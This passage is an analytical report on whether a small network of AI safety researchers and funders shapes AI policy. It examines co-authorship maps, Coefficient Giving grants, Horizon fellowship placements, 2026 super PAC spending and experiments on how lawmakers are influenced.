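A small number of authors lie on most of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most ties, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of these paths, and the top 5%, about 230 people, lie on 88.1%. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% on 86.4%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected authors, and would also happen in a network with no divide between safety and ethics.

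The study also calls the connection between the fields extremely fragile. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the share of paths through the top 1% to zero, but it did the same in the randomised networks, presumably because those 100 people included the entire top 1%. The share through the top 5% fell more slowly in the real network than in the randomised ones. The fields do depend on a few connecting authors, but these results don't show that this dependence is unusually heavy.

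The distances between authors are more informative about the small-circle claim. The table gives the share of author pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, which indicates some separation. Yet ethics authors were slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for same-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

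Most pairs of safety authors were not within seven steps of each other. In a group whose members had all worked with one another, every pair would be one step apart. Safety researchers who publish at conferences are therefore not a small, closely tied group as a whole, although a clique of 20 or 30 could exist among them without changing these averages much.

### Different authors, similar problems

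*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* maps the research topics of AI ethics and AI safety rather than who works with whom. Its 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Each paper's source determined its field, so no paper could count as both.

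One of the two authors then classified every title and abstract by the risks and remedies it discussed. Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination and exclusion, and safety papers with flaws in how people design and test AI systems. Seven kinds of risk appeared in both, including systems that nobody can interpret, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The fields often approached these problems differently. For example, ethics researchers wanted explanations that people affected by an automated decision could act on, while safety researchers wanted to understand a model's inner workings well enough to monitor and control it.

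The language of the two collections has also become more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. That may reflect shared interests, but *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* warns that AI writing tools may simply be making scientific prose more uniform.

Together, the two maps suggest that researchers can study the same problems without working together. An official who heard similar advice about benchmarks from a safety researcher and an ethics researcher would therefore have little reason to suspect that they had coordinated. Ethics researchers also have their own collaborators and conferences, which weakens the idea that one circle speaks for all AI risk experts.

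### The boundary problem

A third map suggests a much more connected field. *What holds AI safety together*, by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, covers 200 AI safety papers by 1,815 authors. More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single network in which a chain of co-authors linked any two people. People with several affiliations made up less than a tenth of the authors but more than 60% of the top quarter by brokerage. Many of them had moved between universities and companies mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but they worked with outsiders less than universities and nonprofits did.

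The students chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the field's canon. They searched LessWrong and other places where safety researchers gather, and checked their choices against four reading lists. One reader replied that the training programme MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding papers from similar programmes could double the collection. Another objected that the selection would shape the conclusions. The students agreed they should compare their results with a larger, less selective set. Papers that a community admires are likely to come from people who already know one another, so a map based on them may exaggerate how connected the wider field is.

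This is an example of the *boundary problem*, the difficulty of deciding which people and relationships to include in a network. Kossinets (2008), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, warns that a network's apparent closure is usually "an artifact of research design". He cites a study of romantic relationships in an American high school that mapped only couples within the school, although more than half of the relationships were with people outside it. A map that leaves out AI safety experts' contacts in law, industry and other sciences can likewise make the experts look self-contained.

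Earlier work by Edward Laumann and colleagues, which Kossinets summarises, distinguishes several ways to draw the boundary:

- The researcher sets a formal rule, such as "everyone who published at these 12 conferences".
- The members decide who belongs. For effective altruism, this would exclude people who share the movement's ideas and donors but reject its name.
- The researcher records who actually deals with whom in a particular setting, such as the drafting of a law.

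Requiring a minimum number of ties or papers also sets a network's boundary. *Missing data in multiplex networks* (2014) lists excluding poorly connected nodes as a cause of missing data. Roytburg and Miller required authors to have at least two papers because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. This excluded 78% of the authors in their collection, including most newcomers and occasional contributors.

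Critics of the alleged circle often start a map with one funder or movement and add only people and organisations tied to it. Any two of them are then at most two steps apart, so the map is certain to be closely connected. The same would be true of a map that started from a chip company, a law school or a trade union. Maps of grants have this weakness, as does The Stanford Review's list of personal ties.

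Suppose 100 people advise a government on AI, and ten of them have all worked with one another, which makes 45 ties. The remaining pairs among the 100 have another 450 ties. A map of the ten alone has a density of 100%, while a map of all 100 has a density of 10% (495 of 4,950 possible ties). The ten are equally close on both maps, but only the larger map can show whether they are the only tight group or one of several, and whether officials listen to them more than to the other 90.

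### A fair test

A fair test would start from policies rather than from people suspected of influence. The investigators would choose a set of AI laws, executive orders and standards in advance, including some that failed and some that prominent safety experts opposed. For each policy, they would identify everyone who gave advice, including company lobbyists, civil rights groups, academics and foreign officials. Hearing records, consultation responses and officials' diaries would supply many of the names, and interviews with the policies' drafters could add those who advised informally.

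The investigators would then record several kinds of tie between the advisers, ignoring their opinions, and look for clusters. To see whether one cluster dominates, they would measure its share of the advisers, of the advisers' contacts with drafters, and of the shortest paths between other advisers and officials. If a cluster with a tenth of the advisers accounted for 60% of the contacts with drafters across many policies, critics would have strong evidence of unequal access. If several clusters had similar shares, or nobody at the centre of the network connected the different camps, the claim that a small circle dominates would look much weaker. The investigators should also apply the same method to another technical field, such as drug regulation, for comparison.

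Researchers have already used parts of this design. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024) drew the boundary of their network around the German debate on AI and collected 6,421 statements by politicians, interest groups, scientific experts and officials from parliamentary debates, government consultations and newspapers. The network links people by what they said, so it cannot show private contacts, but the researchers did not have to assume that any one movement was at the centre.

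*The inner circle revisited* examined the 6,154 board members of Denmark's 1,037 largest corporations and found a cohesive core of 171 people, fewer than 3% of the total. If AI policy has a comparable core, a map that includes a wide range of people should still reveal it.

### Ties that papers do not record

Co-authorship is reliable evidence that people have worked together, at least on small papers, but it misses most other relationships. Two people may share a house, meet at conferences every few months and message each other daily without writing a paper together. A co-authorship map would show no direct tie even between Karnofsky and his wife unless they had published together. A paper with 50 authors, however, creates 1,225 ties, many of them between people who may never have spoken.

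The conference study leaves out preprints, forum posts and the briefings that think tanks write for officials. These omissions are especially serious for policy. A lobbyist who speaks to a minister every week may not appear on its map at all. Adding other kinds of relationship could make the alleged circle look tighter, or show that its members have many ties outside it. Kossinets argues that researchers studying social influence need to consider all relevant kinds of tie together, because people often meet through work, friendship and family at once.

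Even a complete map of these relationships would not measure influence. *What holds AI safety together* states that it examines the structure of collaboration rather than influence. Roytburg and Miller go further and argue that the division between safety and ethics has carried over into global policy. They note that the International AI Safety Report concentrates on technical control, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophe. But their network includes no ties to the officials behind either document, so it cannot show that researchers' choice of co-authors affected what governments wrote.

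People can also form close ties because they already agree, which is the reverse of what critics suspect. If a minister's adviser shares a flat with a safety researcher, the researcher may have changed the adviser's mind, the two may have become friends because they already agreed, or they may avoid discussing work at home because both know how it would look. A map would show all three cases as the same line, and telling them apart would require process tracing.

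## Money and staff placed in government

Payments and job placements are better documented than friendships. The records show who supports the experts and which officials work alongside them, but not whether those officials act differently as a result.

### Where the money trail leads and ends

Investigators of American AI policy can draw on four kinds of public record.

| Record | What it shows | Where the trail ends |
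|---|---|---|
| Grant databases that funders publish | Recipient, amount and purpose | A funder can leave grants out |
| Nonprofits' tax filings | Yearly income, spending and grants to others | Filings appear many months late, and most charities need not name their donors in public |
| Federal lobbying registers | Who pays a lobbyist, how much and on which bills | Nobody records what the lobbyist said, and much research and briefing doesn't count as lobbying |
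| Federal election filings | Donors to political committees, and the committees' payments | The donor may be a nonprofit that hides its own donors, and the payee may be a shell company |

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows in 2022. A year later, Horizon's director did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Tax records give a partial answer. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists Horizon's expenses for three years. The two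 largest totals add up to about $9.5 million, so the Good Ventures gift alone could have paid for both years.

Horizon has also received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs *donor-advised funds*, accounts from which wealthy people recommend grants. The public record names the foundation rather than the person, so the filings don't show whether this money came from the same circle of donors or from people with no interest in AI risk.

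Grant databases have gaps too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for applicants, totals the public grants of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but its author doesn't know how much the funder gives in unpublished grants.

### How far the field depends on one funder

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI grants in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Grant-makers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

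Other funders are much less dominant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute makes grants from a fortune that came largely from a cryptocurrency gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

By a rough calculation, Coefficient pays for between 30% and 60% of the self-described safety field. The September 2025 headcount found about 860 people outside governments and frontier developers. If each costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the field costs about $215 million. If a typical grant lasts two years, half of Coefficient's commitments from 2024 and 2025, or about $260 million, was available to spend in 2025. Some of that paid for computing, students and university laboratories that the headcount left out. Coefficient covered about 60% of the cost of the people counted if half of the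 money reached them, and 30% if a quarter did. The cost per person and the length of grants are guesses, and the calculation leaves out most AI ethics researchers, who have other sources of money.

Grantees also differ in how much they depend on Open Philanthropy. It gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, and supplied almost all of its funding. RAND, a much older think tank, received about $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, but has many other clients. Both told Politico that donors do not control their conclusions. Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, has criticized interpretability research. This is some evidence that grantees can disagree with people close to their funders, though a less famous researcher might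 find that harder.

Few people decide where this money goes. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. These facts strongly support the small-circle claim as it applies to who pays for AI safety research, but the claim is broader than that.

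Most of this spending is a poor measure of political power. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, relayed critics' charge that Moskovitz's network runs a coordinated campaign to shape AI policy. Coefficient says its totals cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes recruitment and training. It does not list policy, although it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. The $1 billion includes laboratory salaries and computing bills, so it is not a lobbying budget.

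Moskovitz and Tuna are also becoming less dominant within Coefficient. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and more than doubled the amount from donors other than Good Ventures. AI therefore received at most about a third of the total.

### Politico's investigation of the Horizon fellowship

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of "more than a dozen AI fellows" in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, remains the main source for the claim that effective altruists put their own people into government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work in federal offices, so the arrangement was legal.

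Horizon fellows were well placed to influence AI law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. At least two fellows attended the Senate's closed forum on AI that September.

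Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that fellows and their allies would draw lawmakers' attention from bias, misinformation and privacy to speculative dangers. She also thought licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet the requirements. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows had a conflict of interest and should not draft laws on subjects in which their funder has a stake. He described the programme as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress.

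The funder had ties to the AI industry. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and a spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. These responses address personal profit, but a donor who expects to give away the returns still has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

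Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursues no policy goals, does not select people for their beliefs about long-term risk and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. But Politico found a document from August 2022 which said that the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, although applicants need not hold any particular worldview. Horizon's site no longer carried this wording.

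The senators' and committees' replies weaken the case that the fellows had a strong influence on AI policy. Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised its fellow. Blumenthal's office would not answer the most important question, whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Offices have reason to play down an outsider's role, but Politico did not identify any provision that a fellow wrote or any senator whose position a fellow changed.

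Its most specific evidence of lobbying concerns someone outside the fellowship. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a rival philanthropic group, and said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, the draft was unfinished. The email is good evidence of an informal channel, but a Horizon fellowship is a formal placement that Horizon announces on its website, so it fits the third part of the small-circle claim less well than critics suggest.

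### More fellows, in both parties

Horizon has grown considerably since then. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, says that more than 80 fellows have received full-time placements since 2022. By July 2026, applicants could expect to join a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). These totals include biotechnology specialists and people who have since left, so they are not directly comparable with Politico's dozen, which counted AI fellows in post at one time.

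In late 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. If each of the 15 placements had been decided by a coin toss, the split would be at least this uneven about 61% of the time, so it is not evidence of favouritism. TechCongress, a similar fellowship, sends equal numbers to each party. Horizon fellows have also worked at the conservative Heritage Foundation. The spread of Horizon's placements counts against the view that the fellowship is a Democratic project, but it is also consistent with a network seeking allies in both parties.

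The Examiner's reporting shifted the accusation from licensing to export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. One fellow worked to support the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority for the best chips, and senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the Act.

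The sequence fits the critics' account. But national security hawks had their own reasons to keep chips from China, and Banks may have wanted a fellow because he already planned to work on the subject. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

RAND has claimed influence more directly. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and once sat on Horizon's advisory board, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming executive action. Heads of think tanks have reason to exaggerate their influence to their staff, and "informed" can mean anything from being cited in a footnote to changing a rule.

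### Moves into the US AI Safety Institute

Some experts have become officials. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models and wrote guidance on them. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Britain's taskforce on advanced AI had already recruited safety researchers.

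Christiano's appointment gave an expert from the alleged circle a senior government post, a stronger position than a temporary fellowship. The other leaders had more varied backgrounds. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who has written a book criticising the power of big philanthropy, became a senior adviser. Mark Latonero, who had worked on technology and human rights, took charge of international engagement. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House's economic staff.

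Under the employment rule, Christiano stopped being an independent expert when he took the job. He made his later decisions as an official, so crediting them to outside experts would require evidence that he followed their advice or brought their proposals with him. The institute had no power to punish developers, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. A change of president can therefore alter an agency's purpose even after experts have helped build it.

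### Election spending on both sides

A *super PAC* is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Both have separate arms for Republicans and Democrats.

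Leading the Future had received $125.79 million by 29 October, according to filings cited in Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Those five contributions make up more than 99% of the total, so this side of the argument also relies on a small group of donors.

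Public First's money is harder to trace because its network includes a nonprofit, Public First Action, that does not have to disclose its donors. Anthropic gave about $40 million to groups linked to the network, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report that draws on Politico. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

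The results below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published while two of Leading the Future's races were undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Supported candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores, a New York Democrat | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

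Other counts are lower. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, puts the AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). ynet gives $44.4 million for groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million for those that favour the industry. The higher figures probably include costs the others omit, such as general advertising, but both breakdowns put the supporters of regulation ahead.

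Filings on candidates do not cover all of this spending. Build American AI, a group tied to Leading the Future, bought more than $5 million of advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas that praised data centres without endorsing a candidate. Journalists found those purchases in broadcasters' records at the Federal Communications Commission. The Intercept discovered that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

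Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its power, because it spent heavily in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one race in which the industry's donors opposed Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

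Campaign spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Public First had more dependable allies in Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, whom it helped to enter Congress, but both had already written major state AI laws. Its money may have decided who won those seats, but both winners already agreed with it on AI.

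The effect of this spending is also hard to separate from the rest of the election. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and Democrats won many races for reasons unrelated to AI. Other technology donors spent far more. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions to all causes at $116 million, mainly for Republicans. But opponents of regulation have an easier task than its supporters, since they only need to block a bill in one chamber.

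### Anthropic's money and independence

Public First presents itself as a check on the AI industry, but one of its largest known backers is a frontier developer. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI donors drown out the public whether or not they want safeguards. The center, which campaigns for stricter election law, counts Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders among a tiny group of companies, executives and investors that has given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors.

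Anthropic stipulated that its gift to the nonprofit could not pay for elections. This keeps the company's own dollars out of campaigns, but it has less effect on the network's total election budget. Suppose a group has $10 million that it needs for research and public education. If a company gives it another $10 million for those purposes only, the group can spend the original $10 million on elections. The condition also means that dividing Anthropic's $40 million by Public First's $63 million does not give Anthropic's share of the campaign.

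Defenders can point out that Leading the Future came first, with about $100 million, and that candidates who favoured regulation needed some protection from it. Few donors outside the AI business could have matched that sum quickly. Anthropic's support for stronger rules is also in line with what many independent experts recommend and with majority opinion in several polls.

A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that suit it. In 2023 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", while Matheny and other safety experts were recommending it to Congress. A group that takes Anthropic's money could show its independence by campaigning for a rule that such experts support and Anthropic opposes. If it campaigns only where the experts and Anthropic agree, outsiders can't tell which of them it is following.

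Anthropic's gifts make it harder to distinguish the influence of independent experts from ordinary company lobbying. If Congress passed a testing law that METR, Public First and Anthropic all supported, legislators might have acted on METR's evidence or responded to the money. METR refuses money from AI companies, so the gifts do not compromise it, but hostile politicians may not make that distinction. The problem could spread if employees of Anthropic and OpenAI become major donors. Coefficient is preparing safety organisations for a possible large increase in philanthropic funding and encouraging staff at frontier developers to leave and start their own projects.

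### What would turn placement into evidence of influence

A fellow in a senator's office has access by definition. To measure the fellow's influence, researchers could compare how the office changes after the fellow arrives with how similar offices without fellows change over the same period. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

Suppose that 20 offices take a fellow and 20 similar offices do not. Researchers count the proposals on catastrophic AI risk that each office makes in a year, and find these averages:

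| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with a fellow | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Similar offices without one | 2 | 5 | +3 |

The first row shows four extra proposals per office, but the second suggests that three of them would have appeared without the fellow, perhaps because of an alarming accident. The fellow might explain the remaining one.

The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful here, because a senator who asks for an AI specialist is probably already planning to do more on AI. The best comparison would be with offices that wanted a Horizon fellow but did not get one, for instance because the candidate chose to work elsewhere. Researchers should also check that the two groups were changing at similar rates for several years before the fellows arrived.

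Offices with TechCongress fellows would make a useful third group for comparison, because any technically trained assistant may help an office write more about AI. If Horizon and TechCongress offices both became more active, but only the Horizon offices focused more on catastrophic risk, that would suggest that the difference came from the beliefs or contacts of Horizon's fellows rather than their expertise. If both groups changed in the same way, the critics' case would be much weaker.

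With only 15 congressional placements, however, one energetic senator could change the average, and a fellow who drafted text for several offices would also affect the comparison group. Researchers would need to pool several years of data and trace how individual bills developed, for instance by comparing the GAIN AI Act with any drafts that Banks's staff wrote before the fellow arrived.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation for donors, relies on interviews with fellows and others in Washington policy. Horizon had placed just over 50people at the time, and every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. The fellows interviewed said that Horizon had affected their decision to enter the field. Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, and did not try to measure the effect on laws. Politico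 and the Washington Examiner identified offices that had fellows, but did not compare them with offices that had none.

Much of the information for such a comparison is already public, since Horizon names its fellows and Congress publishes its members' bills. Horizon would probably have to provide the list of offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one. It could use that list to test its own statement that host offices decide what fellows work on.

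## Interviews and experiments on who lawmakers listen to

Some researchers have studied whom lawmakers listen to by interviewing people who work in policy, who can describe conversations that grant records and staff lists leave out. Others have run field experiments in which they randomly assign politicians to different approaches and compare the responses. Hardly any of this work examines independent AI experts directly, so most of the evidence comes from studies of companies, donors and other areas of policy.

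### How companies reach lawmakers

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI industry influences American policy. They focused on *regulatory capture*, which they define as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. In January and February 2024, Wei interviewed experts in 17 online sessions of 40 to 60 minutes, one of them with a group. The team found the experts through government and civil society organisations, published lists of AI policy specialists, web searches and personal referrals, and tried to include people of different backgrounds and ideologies. It did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

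Two of the interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, and five were with academics and other researchers. The other ten were with people at think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation, four of them in Europe. Wei showed each interviewee a table of channels through which companies might influence policy, and asked which ones mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

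| Channel | Interviews | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings and testify |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shape what academics study, or promote particular researchers, who may then influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Share, withhold or distort information that officials need |
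| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for people of high standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists, and through them officials or the public |

The numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up, so they don't measure how much each channel changes policy. Most of the experts feared that companies would secure weak rules or none at all. The usual charge in public debate is instead that large companies want strict rules to keep out smaller competitors. Most of the experts also thought industry had not yet captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had.

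The study has an obvious bias, because it asks experts about their rivals. Think tanks compete with companies for officials' attention, and company lobbyists answering the same questions might have talked about effective altruist donors instead. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy for work on AI. But what the experts said about advocacy has some outside support. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. Claims about agenda-setting are harder to check this way, because it leaves few records to count.

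Independent experts and their funders could use most of the same channels as companies. A foundation that pays for university research can shape what academics study, as a company can, and a fellow who stays in government keeps old contacts. But Wei did not ask the interviewees to compare the two groups, so the study cannot show which has more influence.

Companies' knowledge of their unreleased models gives them an advantage that outsiders can seldom match. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic was then withholding its Mythos Preview model from public release, so the staff could not easily test it themselves. Even if everything the staff heard was true, the companies could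 choose which results to present.

### A campaign's account of its briefings

ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI, met more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

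García Martínez first looked for politicians interested in AI, but found this slow. She then wrote to others without an introduction, followed up repeatedly, and asked those she met to suggest colleagues. The briefings lasted about 45 minutes. By her estimate, 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools such as ChatGPT for simple tasks. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, so few offices had anyone with time to study AI. Several politicians welcomed hearing about AI's risks, saying that technology firms often lobbied them about its benefits.

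These are the conditions in which Haas expects specialists to gain influence, although García Martínez is an economist by training and does not claim to be an authority on AI. She advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause human extinction. Instead, she quotes a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and shows politicians the signatories, who include Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When politicians suspect the company heads of exaggerating AI's power to attract investors, she points to Hinton and Bengio, who have no such motive, and to employees who gave up valuable shares to speak out.

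Independent experts can therefore affect a meeting they do not attend. Their independence seems to matter most when a politician distrusts the companies, as Haas would expect. But politicians who see the experts and company heads on the same list of signatories may be responding to the company heads, or to Bill Gates, whose signature some of them noticed.

ControlAI ended meetings by asking politicians to publicly support a campaign statement that mentioned extinction and called for regulation of the most powerful AI systems. One in three agreed, although early advisers had said that nobody in Parliament would sign such strong wording. By February 2026, García Martínez had given more than 140 briefings, and ControlAI counted over 100 parliamentarians as supporters. The group had also begun to argue for a ban on superintelligence, which some parliamentarians then discussed publicly, including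 in a House of Lords debate.

As García Martínez points out, signing a statement is better evidence than polite thanks, because politicians are seldom rude to visitors. However, the one-in-three figure covers only politicians who accepted a meeting, and those already worried about AI were probably more likely to accept. The account does not say how many ignored or refused the invitation. It also does not separate supporters who signed because of a briefing from those who would have signed anyway, because AI was improving quickly throughout the campaign and the press was covering its dangers. ControlAI also has a reason to present its work as effective, since it needs donors and volunteers.

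An outsider could check part of the account using *Hansard*, the official record of Parliament, which García Martínez searches before meetings to learn what a member has said about AI. If ControlAI published the date of each meeting, a difference-in-differences study could compare how members' remarks on superintelligence changed after a briefing with how they changed among similar members ControlAI never met.

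ControlAI now also works in the United States, where it says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. That total counts both together, so it could include few lawmakers.

### Attention, access and policy in three experiments

Experiments avoid the main weakness of ControlAI's account because they randomly assign which politicians get which approach. Three experiments measured different stages between a message and a law. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested what makes legislators pay attention to AI. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donors get better access. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether research findings change what politicians do.

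| Experiment | Politicians | What differed at random | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | More than 7,300 US state legislative offices | Emails with a story, with expert information, or with only a description of the sender | Engagement was 34% higher with a story and 28% higher with expert information |
| Kalla and Broockman | 191 offices in the US House of Representatives | Requests for a meeting with "campaign donors" or with "constituents" | 12.5% of offices offered donors the member or chief of staff, and 2.4% offered them to constituents |
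| Hjort and colleagues | 1,818 Brazilian mayors | An invitation to a talk on research about tax reminders | Attending raised use of the reminders by 10 percentage points |

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University and ran their experiment with an AI think tank in late 2021. Every email included an invitation to a webinar for state legislators. They counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Schiff and Schiff explain in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

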